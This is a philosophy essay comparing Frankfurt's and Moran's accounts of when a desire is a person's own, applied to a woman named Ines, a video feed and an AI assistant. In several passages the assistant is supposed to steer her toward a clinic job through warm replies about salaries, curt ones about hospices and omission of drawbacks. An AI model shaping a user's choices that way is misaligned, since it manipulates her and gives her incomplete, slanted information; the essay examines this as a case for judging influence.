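Caring is demanding, and Frankfurt did not make it a condition of identification. In his 2004 lectures, he requires only that a person accept her desires and feelings. When she examines her mind, she finds some that nature and circumstances have put there, which Frankfurt calls "psychic raw material". She may not be proud of them, but if she is willing for them to represent her, she has taken responsibility for them and is active, not passive, when they move her. He describes this acceptance as the default condition, so effortless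 that people seldom notice it. It may come with approval or only with weary resignation.

Identification in this sense also doesn't require the person to want the desire to determine what she does. Frankfurt says that a desire on its own gives her a problem and not a reason. She has to decide whether to give it a place among her priorities, however low, or no place at all. His example of a desire with no place is a father's sudden impulse to kill the son he loves. The father has no reason to act on it, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. Ines can give both the clinic and the hospice a place, and so identify with both desires, before she has any view about which should decide where she applies.

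Holton, citing Frankfurt's later reply to Watson, says that identification should be understood as acceptance and that a person can identify with a desire without endorsing it. This matters for using Frankfurt's theory as a test of influences. In Frankfurt's 1971 account, the unwilling addict's opposition to his desire gave us grounds to complain about whatever had addicted him. If identification is acceptance, he can remove those grounds by ceasing to oppose his desire. Similarly, the video feed currently fails the test because Ines objects to her desire to watch. If she watches for another three years and comes to think that this is just what her evenings are like, the feed will pass, though nothing about it will have improved. Fatigue, which in the 1971 account only stopped people from questioning their desires further, can now be enough to make a desire their own.

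*Identification and Autonomy*, a dissertation on Frankfurt, makes the related argument that his idea of identification became so broad that it no longer separates the desires that are truly a person's own from those that merely move her to act.

Frankfurt has a reasonable defense, because he was asking which desires belong to a person and which she must answer for. Acceptance seems about the right test for that. A man who has long been resigned to his bad temper, for example, can't disclaim it when he shouts at a waiter. Whether someone was treated well in being influenced is a separate question, because she can be answerable for a desire that she should never have had to put up with.

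A test of influences based on endorsement therefore needs to require approval, meaning that the person sees something good in the desire. Contentment is not enough, particularly when it comes from habit or tiredness. This stricter test will often be inconclusive, because people rarely consider whether they approve of everyday desires such as wanting toast. But it does distinguish between the two things Ines accepts in this story. She can say what is good about the clinic job (the skill, the hours and the rent), whereas the resigned Ines of three years from now could not say what is good about the videos.

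### Bratman's policies and Velleman's doubts

In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason*, Michael Bratman keeps Frankfurt's idea that identification involves a decision but changes what the decision is about. On his account, a person identifies with a desire when they decide to treat it as a reason in their practical reasoning and planning, and actually do so. The decision is usually a policy. Ines might adopt a policy of giving weight to pay only until her rent is safe, or of never treating the arrival of another video as a reason to stay up.

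The advantage of a policy over another desire is that it settles which desires count when a person deliberates, and it does so from one month to the next. Bratman thinks a person's plans and policies have authority because they tie her life together over time. If she dropped them whenever she felt like it, she could not coordinate what she does today with what she will do in June. Policies can conflict, so Bratman borrows from Frankfurt the condition that she be satisfied with her policy, which here means that no other policy of hers conflicts with it.

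This account handles the case of the bad winter better than satisfaction alone did. Ines no longer minds the videos, but she has not decided to treat her desire to watch them as a reason for anything, so she doesn't identify with it. The account's weakness is that a person can be estranged from a policy. A woman may firmly follow a rule of never asking for help for decades, with no competing rule, and then come to see it as something her father frightened her into. Bratman could say that once she sees it this way, she is no longer satisfied with it. But that would mean the rule was fully hers until then, which seems strange.

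David Velleman (2001), in *Identification and Identity*, is suspicious of the whole search. He discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Freud thought the man became ill because he acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred, so the two never mixed and he stayed torn between them. As Peeters recounts the argument, Velleman concludes that the patient was suffering from something like Frankfurt's cure, because he had treated his hatred as an outlaw. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, whereas someone who rejects a desire in his sense may be fully conscious of it. That answers the comparison with Freud's patient, but not Velleman's broader charge that people who identify with some of their motives are imagining themselves to be those motives, which he calls a common defensive fantasy. The jealous student who congratulates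 his rival, for example, may like to think that only his generosity was really him.

In the essay collection *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) argues that the word "self" marks a way in which a person thinks of something as her own or as herself, and that it picks out different things in memory, in shame and in self-control. He rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that the self is a part of a person's psychology, a core of traits and attitudes without which she would not be herself. A person who no longer knows who she is has a self-image that has stopped making sense to her, but she is still the same person. If he is right, we shouldn't expect to find one set of desires that are Ines, with the others merely happening to her, and the search for one was bound to mislead.

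That still leaves the question of what it takes for her, and not just one of her desires, to bring about an action. In Velleman's best-known example, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, grows angry, and ends the friendship. He realizes afterwards that his grievances had led him to decide on this without his knowing it. Bratman can reply that the man decided to end the friendship but not to treat his resentment as a reason. Velleman himself thinks the man did not act on what he saw as reasons. He suggests that a very general motive, the desire to do what one has reason to do, plays the agent's part in an action. This motive has a special status because a person who tries to step back from it and ask whether it should move her is already looking for reasons, and so is already acting on it. That would end the regress, but since the motive is behind everything Ines does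 for a reason, we can't use it to decide whether the hospice or the clinic is more her own. For that we would need to look at her reasons, which would bring us back to something close to Watson's values.

### Is it better to be undivided?

Throughout these revisions, Frankfurt held that people do well to be wholehearted, or undivided about which desires they stand behind. Simon Feldman and Allan Hazlett reject this ideal in *In Defense of Ambivalence*. They call a person ambivalent when she identifies with an inconsistent set of desires. The unwilling addict has conflicting desires but is still wholehearted, because he is entirely on the side of refraining. Ines is also wholehearted about the videos, even while she is watching them, though she may be ambivalent about her career.

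Frankfurt called ambivalence "a disease of the will". His case for wholeheartedness in the 2004 lectures begins with self-examination. When we step back from our desires, we lose the easy spontaneity of animals and become liable to doubt and inner conflict. Frankfurt agrees with Spinoza that the highest good we can hope for is a kind of acquiescence to being who we are, and he suggests this is because it repairs the division that reflection caused. He also makes the practical argument that a person who is divided about what she loves will work against it, so part of her will be disappointed however things turn out. He concedes that it is sometimes only reasonable to be drawn in several directions, but he denies that ambivalence is ever desirable for its own sake.

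Feldman and Hazlett charitably interpret Frankfurt's ideal as the claim that being wholehearted is normally better for a person's wellbeing. A few odd exceptions wouldn't refute that, so they look for recognizable kinds of exception. Their character Sergio has been dating David for some months. They dance, hike and cook together, but David groans whenever Sergio wants to discuss what a television show means. Sergio is torn between staying and leaving. He could become wholehearted by leaving, and be miserably lonely, or by committing himself, and perhaps stop seeing David's faults. Or he could take one side but still have the unwanted feelings, now alien to him, which might be worse than being torn.

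Sergio's case shows that curing ambivalence can do more harm than good. It doesn't show that ambivalence is good, since he would be better off with a partner who liked both dancing and ideas. Feldman and Hazlett recognize this, and their second case is meant to avoid the problem. John grew up in an Inuit community and loves its traditions, including the annual whale hunt. At college he came to care just as deeply about animals. When he goes home for the summer, he wants to join the hunt and wants not to. Better luck would not resolve his conflict, because the hunt is essential to the tradition and killing the whale is essential to the hunt. From his point of view, the wholehearted hunters and the wholehearted activists are both missing something. His ambivalence responds to two real goods, and Feldman and Hazlett argue that he could not be loyal to both without it.

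That last step is a little hasty, because John could decide to stay ashore this year, stand by the decision, and still love the tradition and regret what he missed. He would be undivided about what to do while remaining responsive to both goods. Frankfurt's later account allows this, since John can keep both desires among his priorities and rank one lower. But if wholeheartedness allows that much inner conflict, it is a more modest ideal than the language of disease and health suggests. If it requires John to stop caring about one of the two goods, Feldman and Hazlett are right that he would be worse off.

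Jech gives another reason to doubt the stronger ideal. Frankfurt denies that anything is worth caring about independently of what people already care about, so he cannot say that John would be right to give up one love and wrong to give up the other. On his view, either surgery would leave John equally whole. Jech argues that wholeheartedness is universally desirable only if reason or some other standard can tell us what deserves our love.

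Ambivalence also affects how we should read a person's answer about an influence. Suppose Ines says she endorses wanting the clinic job but hates the thought of never working in a hospice. A test that accepted only wholehearted endorsement would count this against the assistant. But the assistant could then pass the test by doing more of what made its influence suspect. After another six months of warm replies about salaries and short ones about hospices, Ines might lose what is left of her older desire and endorse the new one without reservation.

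## How does Moran explain knowing what one wants?

All of these tests depend on what Ines tells us. We ask her whether she minds wanting the videos and whether she is torn about the clinic, and we usually take her word for it. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), a book about self-knowledge, tries to explain why we do. Moran argues that people don't normally learn what they want by observing themselves. They consider what is worth wanting, and their conclusion settles what they want. This suggests another way to tell whether a desire is someone's own, by looking at her reasons for it instead of at a further desire.

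Moran begins with two familiar facts. Ines can usually say what she believes, wants or intends without consulting evidence about herself, whereas other people have to rely on her words and behavior. Other people also give special weight to what she says about these things. Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, points out that this combination is puzzling, because a lack of evidence normally counts against a claim. If Ines said what her flatmate wanted but had no evidence for it, we would ignore her.

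### The transparency condition

Suppose a friend asks Ines whether she thinks the last bus has gone. She looks at the clock and tries to remember the timetable rather than examining her mind, just as she would if he had asked whether the bus had gone. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave a similar example. To say whether you think there will be a third world war, you have to consider the same facts as you would to say whether there will be one.

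Moran calls a statement of belief an avowal if the speaker makes it by considering whether the belief is true. Such a statement meets what he calls the transparency condition. When Ines says she thinks the bus has gone, she tells her friend what she believes, but she also commits herself to the claim that the bus has gone, so she is wrong if it then comes round the corner.

It is odd that Ines can answer a question about her own mind by thinking about a bus, since the bus could have gone without her believing it, and she could believe it had gone when it hadn't. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, answers that she may do so if her view of the reasons determines what she believes. If she concluded that the bus had gone and then had to find out whether she believed it, there would have been no point in thinking about the timetable. Usually she doesn't have to take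 this further step, so when she reaches a conclusion about the bus, she also learns what she believes.

If Moran is right, the two puzzling facts have the same explanation. Ines needs no evidence about herself because such evidence has no bearing on where the bus is, and her word carries weight because she is making up her mind, which nobody else can do for her. But this holds only to the extent that her reasons determine her belief.

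Moya finds a gap in the explanation. Moran concedes that someone can reach a conclusion about the bus without noticing that she now has a belief about it, so her reasoning alone doesn't give her knowledge of the belief. Moya thinks Moran merely repeats that she can answer the question of what she believes by thinking about the bus. Moran holds that once the question comes up, she is entitled to treat her conclusion as the answer, because nobody could reason without assuming this. That may not satisfy someone who wants to know how the knowledge arises. For judging influences, however, the link between a person's reasons and her attitudes matters more than how she comes to know about it.

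Moran doesn't claim that this link always holds. In the 2004 replies, Moran treats transparency as a demand that people can fail to meet, not as a logical truth about them, and compares it to the demand that we avoid contradicting ourselves. People do hold contradictory beliefs, but someone who notices a contradiction in her own has to respond to it, even if only by becoming less confident. Similarly, a man with a phobia of house spiders can't discover his fear by considering whether they are dangerous, because he knows they are harmless. He still has to admit that their harmlessness is relevant, or we would not understand his state as fear.

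### Two questions about wanting

"I don't know what I want" can mean two things. If Ines says it while reading a menu, she hasn't yet chosen her lunch. She faces what Moran calls a deliberative question, "What shall I want here?", and answers it by making up her mind. If she says it after leaving her third boyfriend in a year, she may suspect that she wants something she hasn't recognized. She then faces a theoretical question, "What do I in fact want?", and answers it by discovering something that was already true of her. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) traces transparency to the fact that people normally let their answer to the deliberative question settle the theoretical one.

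The two questions are easy to confuse. Moran describes someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to take a job, dislikes the result, and wants to toss again to make sure. Suppose Ines does this, and her heart sinks when the coin comes up heads, for the clinic. She was attending to the prospect of working there and to whatever made it unpleasant, so she should now think about those things, though she might say that the coin has revealed what she wanted all along. A second toss can't help her, because she doesn't need it if she accepts the first result, and rejecting the first shows that she may reject the second too.

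We apply transparency to desire by asking whether something is worth wanting instead of whether it is true. In *Replies to Critics* (2007), Moran gives the example of planning a trip and concluding that one would rather fly than take the train. Someone who reaches this conclusion already wants to fly and needs no further step to acquire the desire.

However, desire fits the condition less well than belief does. Moran admits that we can see a stick of gum or a trip to Geneva as worth wanting in some way without wanting either. Ines can think midwifery is splendid work and not want to be a midwife. People also want things they consider worthless. Moran's example is wanting something precisely because it is trivial and disgusting. Josep Prades, a critic Moran replied to in 2007, denies that an agent has to see her goal as good or worth pursuing at all.

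Moran responds by interpreting "worth wanting" very broadly. The thing must appeal to the person in some light, even if what appeals is that it is disgusting. This is plausible, since it is hard to make sense of someone who pursues a thing but sees nothing in it. But seeing something in what one wants is then a very weak form of approval. Ines can say that the videos are sometimes funny and that the next one might be. If a test of influences required only that, the feed would pass. We also need to know whether her overall judgment about watching affects her desire to watch.

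### Accepting an attitude on the evidence

Moran's main example of a failure of transparency is a woman in therapy. She concludes from her dreams, her slips and her therapist's interpretations that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. Suppose the parent died of an illness. When she thinks about the parent, she finds nothing to be angry about. She can truthfully report her anger, but she can't avow it. Moran calls this kind of report attribution, which means ascribing an attitude to oneself on evidence, as an observer would.

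Moran imagines the woman's powers of self-observation improving until she can read her own mind instantly and without mistakes, like a telepath who receives only her own thoughts. She would still be unable to speak for her anger. If we reminded her that the parent had done nothing wrong, she could agree and add that she was as angry as ever. Her anger no longer depends on her view of the parent, so thinking about him neither supports nor weakens it.

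More evidence would not help her to avow it either. To show why, Moran borrows Wittgenstein's remark that we say "I hope you'll come", but not "I believe I hope you'll ...". If a host said the second, adding that she was quite certain of it would not make her guest feel more welcome. The guest wants the host to express the hope itself, which she has not yet done, however well she observes herself.

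A person may be able to avow an attitude that doesn't depend on the reasons they give for it. Jonathan Lear, in comments on the book, described a patient, Mr. A, who finds betrayal wherever he looks. Mr. A easily avows his sense of betrayal, because when he considers the people around him, as the transparency condition requires, he finds reasons to think they have betrayed him. Moran agrees that avowal can be part of a person's defenses, since life is ambiguous enough that people can find reasons for almost anything. So Ines's fluent explanation of why she wants the clinic job is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that her desire depends on the reasons she gives.

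### The gambler's resolution

Moran uses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre to show that a person can be estranged from his own decisions, just as the woman in therapy is estranged from a feeling. A gambler has sincerely resolved to stop. When he comes near the tables again, he looks to his resolution to hold him back, but finds only the memory of having felt strongly about it.

Moran thinks the gambler is treating his resolution as a fact about himself, like a barrier he put up yesterday that ought to stop him today. His wife can treat it this way and rely on his decision even if she thinks he made it for poor reasons. The gambler can't, because his resolution is only as strong as his conviction about the reasons for it, and he has stopped thinking about those reasons in order to estimate how reliable he is. If he needs evidence that he will keep his resolution, he is already not fully resolved.

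The gambler could evade the problem by telling his wife to forget his history because this time he has really decided, or by telling her that she knows the odds as well as he does and should plan accordingly. The first is an evasion because he does have that history, and the second because whether he gambles, unlike tomorrow's weather, is up to him. Moran says that when the gambler announces he isn't going, his friends are right not to believe him, because he can no longer know what he will do by deciding to do it.

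Ines is in much the same position at bedtime. If her flatmate asks when she will turn the light off, the truthful answer is about one o'clock, whatever Ines has resolved. She knows this the same way her flatmate does, from a year of late nights.

### Brute and judgment-sensitive desires

Not every desire depends on reasons. Hunger and fatigue come over us, and we may feel them just as strongly when we can't explain them. Moran compares such brute desires to an obstacle in one's path or a broken leg, which a person has to deal with whether or not it makes sense to her. Other desires, such as wanting to change jobs, learn French or avoid being seen, depend on what the person thinks is desirable about these things. Thomas Nagel called these desires "motivated", and Moran also uses Scanlon's term for them, "judgment-sensitive".

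A judgment-sensitive desire depends on the person's beliefs in two ways. For example, a man might want a new job because he thinks it will be easier on his back, and then learn that it involves more heavy lifting than his current one. He has lost his justification for wanting the job, and we also expect him to stop wanting it, or at least to want it less. He might still want it just as much, but then other people can fairly criticize him, and he may be baffled by himself.

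A desire can be judgment-sensitive even if the person who has it didn't reason her way to it. Moran points out that few of our desires or beliefs come from explicit deliberation. When Ines hears drops on the window, she believes that it is raining without consciously inferring it. Unlike a toothache, her belief is still the kind of thing that could be the conclusion of reasoning. Her wish to work in a hospice also came without deliberation, from watching her grandmother's nurses. But she could have reached the same desire by thinking about the work, and when she had a bad week on a ward for the dying, she asked herself whether she had been wrong about it.

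### Acting on one's own mind

Moran distinguishes two ways of being active with respect to a desire, using the example of a man who pinches himself. The man does the pinching, but he is passive in feeling the sensation it causes, even though he produced it on purpose. Moran thinks that an attitude such as hoping for rain is more like the pinching than the sensation, because it is part of the person's thinking rather than an effect of that thinking on him.

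In another of Moran's examples, a man concludes that he really wants to cancel his trip to Isfahan until he can stay longer than a week. He is active with respect to this desire because it follows his view of what is worth doing. But in one sense he has very little control over it, because if he came to think a week was long enough, he could not keep the desire just by choosing to.

People can also produce desires in themselves by training, taking drugs, enlisting their friends, or throwing themselves into a situation that forces a certain response. Moran says that a person is passive with respect to a desire he acquires in this way, even though he inflicted it on himself. Suppose a man pays a hypnotist to make him long for a run every morning. The treatment works, and he is delighted. A month later his doctor tells him that running is ruining his knees, and he believes her, but the longing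 is as strong as before. He chose to have this desire, but it doesn't depend on what he thinks of running. It would come to depend on his reasons if he later discovered that he loved the empty streets, and would give them up for the sake of his knees.

Moran calls these two kinds of responsibility for an attitude internal and external. When a person exercises external control, she treats her own mind much as she might treat someone else's. To change a friend's mind, I can flatter her or use considerations that I think are worthless, provided they will work on her. Daniel Dennett had claimed in the 1970s that we change our own minds this way too. On his account, a person who acts on a second-order desire schools herself and offers herself arguments, threats and bribes until she has the first-order desire she was after. In a footnote, Moran replies that people can do this but seldom do. The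 traveler decides to fly by thinking about trains and planes, not by first selecting the desire to fly as a good one to have and then persuading herself to have it.

Moran seems to be right about the ordinary case, but he may underestimate how much self-management a sensible person needs. In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer describes a trainee pilot who knows that her bodily sense of the plane's position can mislead her and that she should trust the instruments. Under stress, she may follow her gut anyway, so she relies on warning buzzers and an attentive co-pilot. McGeer argues that a person can judge that something is true without having all the dispositions of someone who believes it, so there may be more work to do after deliberation ends.

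McGeer's other example comes from George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. Farebrother, a clergyman, loves a woman who has promised herself to a weak young man on condition that he reforms. The young man begins to gamble, and Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. He protects his better intention by telling the young man about the temptation. It would be strange to see this as a sign of poor psychological health. McGeer adds that a person whose attitudes follow smoothly from her reasoning may be worse off than Farebrother if she is good at reasoning herself into self-deception.

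Moran denies that he meant there is anything wrong with external aids. A smoker may well need them, but he can't yet say with authority that he has lost his desire to smoke, because he has to wait and see whether they work. This reply is reasonable and compatible with McGeer's main point. If Ines starts leaving her phone in the kitchen at night, she will be governing herself sensibly, but she will also be conceding that her desire for the videos doesn't respond to her opinion of them.

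Passivity isn't always a loss of control, though. Moran distinguishes taking a pill and waiting for it to work from letting oneself be carried along by a passion whose meaning isn't yet clear. The second is more like following a piece of music or a mathematical proof. The person doesn't decide where it leads, but she has to pay attention, and she can get it right or wrong. Ines was passive in this way at her grandmother's bedside. The nurses' work moved her before she could say why, and she came to understand it better by continuing to watch.

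### How much of the mind is formed for us

Heal (2004), in *Moran's authority and estrangement*, objects that Moran gives reason too large a part in people's mental lives. She says that she is passive with respect to many of her beliefs, in the strong sense that she has no option but to keep holding them. Moran describes people as using reason to make up their minds, but Heal writes that to a considerable extent "we have our minds formed for us" by factors beyond our control.

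Moran accepts most of this. People can't adopt beliefs at will, and they form most of them without deliberating. In the book he claims only that people can reach conclusions on the basis of reasons, which Heal presumably doesn't deny. Moran then considers perception, where we seem to have least control. When he looks around his kitchen, he can't help believing that various things are lying there, but that is because he has no reason to doubt his eyes. If experimenters had told him that what he was about to see would be unreal, he might not believe what he saw. So even a belief he can't help having can be sensitive to his other beliefs, although Moran admits that appearances sometimes override our better judgment.

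Moran's reply to Heal shifts the question from where an attitude came from to what would happen to it now if the person's reasons changed. My belief that the stove is hot may come entirely from my senses, and my love of the sea entirely from my parents, yet both may still respond to what I learn. The reply is weaker if the same outside influences also formed the person's sense of what counts as a reason. A boy whose family taught him to despise the people of the next town might respond to every new fact about them and still despise them, because his family also taught him how to interpret such facts. Moran's reply shows that people whose minds were formed by others can still respond to reasons, but it doesn't show that this influence never impairs their ability to do so.

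### A test derived from Moran

We can derive a test of influences from Moran's account of judgment-sensitive desires, though he was not trying to judge influences himself. An influence passes if the person would lose the resulting desire when she came to see her reasons for it as bad, and fails if she would keep the desire anyway. This test resembles responsiveness to reasons, discussed among the rivals to endorsement, but it relies on the reasons the person herself accepts, so nobody else has to decide whether they are good enough.

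The test needs two qualifications. First, it should apply only to desires that we expect to respond to reasons. The smell from a bakery can make a passer-by hungry, and his hunger won't go away when he reflects that he has just had lunch, but the baker has done nothing wrong. Second, a desire may take time to fade. A woman who has broken off her engagement for excellent reasons may go on wanting the man back for months, and we should not conclude that he brainwashed her. The test should depend on whether her reasons affect the desire at all.

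The video feed fails the test. The test applies to Ines's desire to watch because wanting to watch something, unlike a brute state such as fatigue, normally depends on expecting it to be worth watching. We can suppose that her desire did so at first, and that in the early weeks a run of dull clips was enough to make her put the phone away. Now she watches through the dull ones, and her settled view that none of it is worth the lost sleep makes no difference to her desire. The feed has helped to turn a desire that responded to her reasons into one that doesn't.

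The feed also fails Frankfurt's test, but only because Ines objects to the desire. It would fail Moran's test even if she became too resigned to object, because she would still say, if asked, that watching wasn't worth two hours a night, and she would go on watching.

The clinic job is harder to judge. Ines can avow her desire for it, and she cites the skill involved, the regular hours and the rent. Frankfurt's test required only that she be content to let this desire move her. For the present test, we need to know whether she would still want the job if her reasons turned out to be mistaken. Suppose she spends a day at the clinic and learns that the nurses mostly sell follow-up treatments, work every Saturday, and start on little more than a hospice would pay. If she loses interest over the next few weeks, her desire depended on her reasons, however much the assistant encouraged it. If she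 wants the job as much as before and starts talking about the staff discount and the handsome building, her original reasons probably weren't sustaining the desire. The assistant's daily praise would be a likelier explanation, and its influence would fail the test.

Ines can't settle this just by examining her feelings, because she would feel equally sincere either way. She would learn more by arranging the visit than by asking the assistant about the clinic, because the assistant might not mention the Saturdays.

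## Where do Frankfurt and Moran disagree?

If Ines still wants the clinic job just as much after her visit, the assistant's influence fails the test derived from Moran. Frankfurt need not fault her desire, because he thinks that what people care about gives them their reasons and does not itself rest on reasons. She may simply have come to care about working there.

Frankfurt and Moran debated the matter in *Contours of Agency* (2002), a collection of essays on Frankfurt's work that contains Moran's "Frankfurt on Identification: Ambiguities of Activity in Mental Life" and Frankfurt's reply. Moran returned to the subject in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love* (2007), about a short book Frankfurt based on lectures he gave in 2000.

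### Responding and identifying

Frankfurt and Moran both want to explain what makes a thought or desire someone's own in a stronger sense than merely occurring in their mind, and both think it has to do with being active. Garnett (2017), in *Agency and Inner Freedom*, quotes a passage on an obsessional thought from Moran's 2002 essay. The thought is the person's own in a weak, "empirical" sense, because it occurs in his mind and nobody else's, but it may seem to come to him from outside.

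Frankfurt explains what makes a person active in wanting something by her attitude to the desire. She wants it to move her or, in his later work, at least accepts it. According to Kubala's (2018) review of Moran's collected essays, *The Philosophical Imagination*, Moran's 2002 essay instead explains this activity by the person's responsiveness to reasons. On this view, she can be active in wanting something without having any opinion about the desire.

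According to one later account, Frankfurt replied that this leaves the main thing unexplained, which is when a response is fully a person's own. People can respond to reasons more or less actively, so we still need the idea of identification to explain this. For example, a man from a thrifty family might lose interest in anything as soon as he sees the price. His desires respond to a consideration, the price, but we may doubt that *he* is responding to it.

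Moran's account handles the thrifty man fairly well. If he thinks the price is a good reason not to buy a coat he can easily afford, his loss of interest follows from his own judgment. If he thinks it is a silly reason and loses interest anyway, he is passive by Moran's standard, because he isn't responding to anything he accepts as a reason.

Defenders of Moran treat the ability to respond to reasons as basic and use it to explain identification. This avoids Watson's regress, because a desire no longer needs a higher-order attitude to give it authority. But many philosophers hope to explain a person's activity entirely by mental states and events causing one another, and they can't if they must take her ability to respond to reasons for granted.

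### Love, belief and choice

In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt says that "what we love is not up to us", because love is not under our immediate voluntary control. Moran replies that very little is under that kind of control. He can't get to his workplace just by deciding to go, since the journey also depends on many things outside him, and he can't recall a name just by deciding to. If lacking immediate control made people passive, they would be passive in nearly everything they do.

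Belief is a more useful comparison. When Ines calculates a dose and gets forty milligrams, she can't choose to believe that the answer is fifty, but she still did the calculation. Frankfurt himself says that we may be as unable to choose what we love as we are to choose what reason requires. Moran accepts this and uses it against him. A person can reason without being able to believe whatever she likes, so she could also have an active part in what she cares about without being able to choose it at will.

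In *Reasons and Passions*, an essay from the same collection as the exchange, Scanlon (2002) separates two senses of "up to us". In one sense, a conclusion is up to a person if it depends on her judgment. In the other, she must also be free to go either way, as when she has good reasons for each of two careers. Whether the prospect of broken bones counts against jumping from a moving car is up to Scanlon only in the first sense, because the answer is so clear that he couldn't decide differently. And when someone like Martin Luther says he could not have acted otherwise, he is stressing how fully the act was his own.

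Frankfurt's point about choice therefore doesn't show that love is passive, but Moran can't show that love is active just by comparing it with belief. Ines is active in believing that the dose is forty milligrams because she has grounds for it. Frankfurt denies that love needs grounds, so Moran has to say what love responds to.

Moran's answer, which Hutto quotes in another review of *The Philosophical Imagination*, is that loving and caring are "essentially active responses to something else" and are answerable to the norms of that thing. He compares them to idly stroking a surface. A particular pleasure comes only from stroking certain surfaces in certain ways, so stroking can go well or badly even though it isn't a form of judgment.

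This is convincing about the way people love. A father who learns that his daughter hates being teased will stop teasing her. But Frankfurt can agree, since he thinks that loving someone involves treating her interests as reasons. It is harder to say whether the father's love itself, and not just how he shows it, needs to be justified by anything about her. Scanlon distinguishes what love involves from what it is based on. He thinks love always involves seeing certain things as reasons, but that it is often inappropriate to ask for reasons for loving a person.

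Scanlon also disagrees with Frankfurt about why love makes demands on people. Frankfurt traces love's authority to the lover's own identity, so people who betray what they love also betray themselves. Scanlon finds this a little too self-referential, because he would be devastated by the thought of betraying the person he loves. That seems true to how people love, and it fits Moran's idea of transparency, since the lover is thinking about the other person and not about his own commitments.

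### Where to begin asking how to live

Frankfurt has another argument for putting caring before reasons. Suppose Ines asks how she should live. She needs criteria for telling a better life from a worse one, but choosing them would already mean deciding what makes one life better than another, which is what she wanted to find out. Frankfurt calls the question "systematically inchoate", because she can't say exactly what she is asking until she knows the answer. He concludes that she must first answer the factual question of what she actually cares about.

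Moran agrees that Ines has to start with some beliefs, cares and goals, but points out that every inquiry starts this way. The builders of the first thermometers had to rely on their sense of hot and cold to test them, but could later use the thermometers to correct that sense. Reasoning from what one already accepts begs the question only if one can't revise those starting points along the way. So Ines has good reason to begin with what she cares about, but she needn't treat it as fixed.

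Frankfurt could allow Ines to revise what she cares about, as long as each change draws on something else she cares about. She might decide that regular hours matter less than she had thought because she cares more about being useful. The two philosophers would still disagree about what makes such a change an improvement. Frankfurt says that such reasoning aims at confidence, not truth. Moran's comparison with theoretical inquiry suggests that Ines could get the answer right or wrong, though the review doesn't say what would make an answer right. The difference matters for Ines because a year of praise can make a person confident whether or not she has chosen well.

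Moran also thinks that Frankfurt's idea of reasons is too narrow. He says that a request for reasons is often an invitation to make one's caring intelligible. A woman who cares a great deal about her allotment can tell a friend about the quiet there and about her father, who taught her to dig. She isn't trying to prove that everyone should care about allotments, and she won't have to give hers up if the friend is unmoved. Counting such explanations as reasons makes it much easier to believe that people have reasons for what they love.

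### Unity and ambivalence

Most philosophers accept that reasons come to an end somewhere. Moran asks why Frankfurt thinks they end in love rather than in habit or inertia. Part of Frankfurt's answer is that caring holds a person's life together. If we cared about nothing, some of our desires might last for a while, but we would have no part in deciding which. He adds that we need final ends, things we want for their own sake. If we pursued everything only as a means to something else, our activity would always feel unfinished, and we would lose interest in it.

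Moran doubts that people need much unity. Someone can enjoy both Schubert and the blues singer John Lee Hooker, take pride in her job, and dream of a completely different life, and it is hard to see what argument would persuade her to find a common theme. Final ends wouldn't necessarily provide one, since people who play tennis for its own sake may still play half-heartedly or get bored with it. To unify a life, an end would have to be important enough to shape all of it, and Moran thinks we admire many lives without such an end.

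Frankfurt also compares a divided will to a contradiction in one's beliefs. Moran objects that two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, while two conflicting desires may both be for something good. A person can also try to change the circumstances that make the desires conflict. If Ines puts up with being torn between the clinic and the hospice for a while, she may find a hospice that pays enough to cover her rent. If she quickly gives up on one for the sake of peace, she won't look. Moran warns that people can become wholehearted by caring about less, just as they can avoid mistakes by having fewer beliefs.

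### What a desire is

Much of this comes from a disagreement about desire itself. Frankfurt writes that passions such as jealousy and craving move us by "sheer brute force" and have no authority over us until we give them some. Scanlon thinks this describes few of the states we ordinarily call desires. In his view, wanting something usually involves having the impression that we have a reason to pursue it.

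Scanlon imagines being a teacher who hates a pupil's father and wants to keep the girl out of a leading role in the school play. He judges that the father's pleasure is no reason to deny her the part, but it keeps striking him as one, and this gives the desire its pull. Scanlon calls the first impression a "seeming" and the considered judgment an "assessing". He had always pictured Frankfurt's unwilling addict the same way, as someone who keeps thinking how good the drug would feel but judges that this isn't a good enough reason to take it. On rereading Frankfurt, he suspected that the addict was meant to be a man overpowered by an urge he sees no reason at all to satisfy.

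If desires are brute forces, we have to add something to a desire before it counts as the person's own, and a higher-order attitude is the obvious candidate. Moran's account fits a different view, on which a desire already involves seeing a reason. The person's judgment is then involved from the start, and we need a special explanation only for desires that persist against it. Frankfurt's later view, on which people accept their desires by default, is harder to combine with the idea that desires are brute forces, because it isn't clear why anyone should accept a brute force by default.

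Neither picture fits every desire. Moran allows that hunger is brute. But people most often worry about influence on desires such as wanting a job, wanting a product or wanting a political party to win, and nearly all of these are of the kind Scanlon describes.

### Four cases

Four invented cases show where the two accounts differ. Ruth has tried for years to give up smoking. She hates her craving for cigarettes and gives in to it most evenings. Dana knew exercise would do her good but never felt like it, so she installed an app to make her want to run, and it worked. Agnes loves her brother, who is rude to her and doesn't repay what he borrows, and she can't say why he deserves her love. Joan began to learn Norwegian because her family believed her great-grandfather came from Bergen. A cousin has now found that he came from Grimsby, but Joan is still learning the language.

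| Case | Is it her own, for Frankfurt? | Is it her own, for Moran? | What the texts leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's craving | No, because she rejects it | No, if it persists whatever she thinks of smoking | Whether such a craving is brute, like hunger |
| Dana's wish to run | Yes, because she wants it to move her | Only if it depends on what she thinks of running | Whether it matters how the app works |
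| Agnes's love | Yes, and it needs no justification | Probably, if it responds to her brother | How far love must respond to the person loved |
| Joan's aim | Yes, if she now cares about it for itself | Yes, if she now sees something else in it | What happens to a commitment when its reason proves false |

Frankfurt and Moran agree about Ruth, though for different reasons. Scanlon would not let her disown the craving so completely, because he thinks even the reactions we reject can show something about us. In one of his examples, a husband has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter but has to remind himself to consider them when he makes plans. She may appreciate the effort and still reasonably wish he didn't need the reminder. Ruth's craving may not show much about her character, but a spiteful impulse would.

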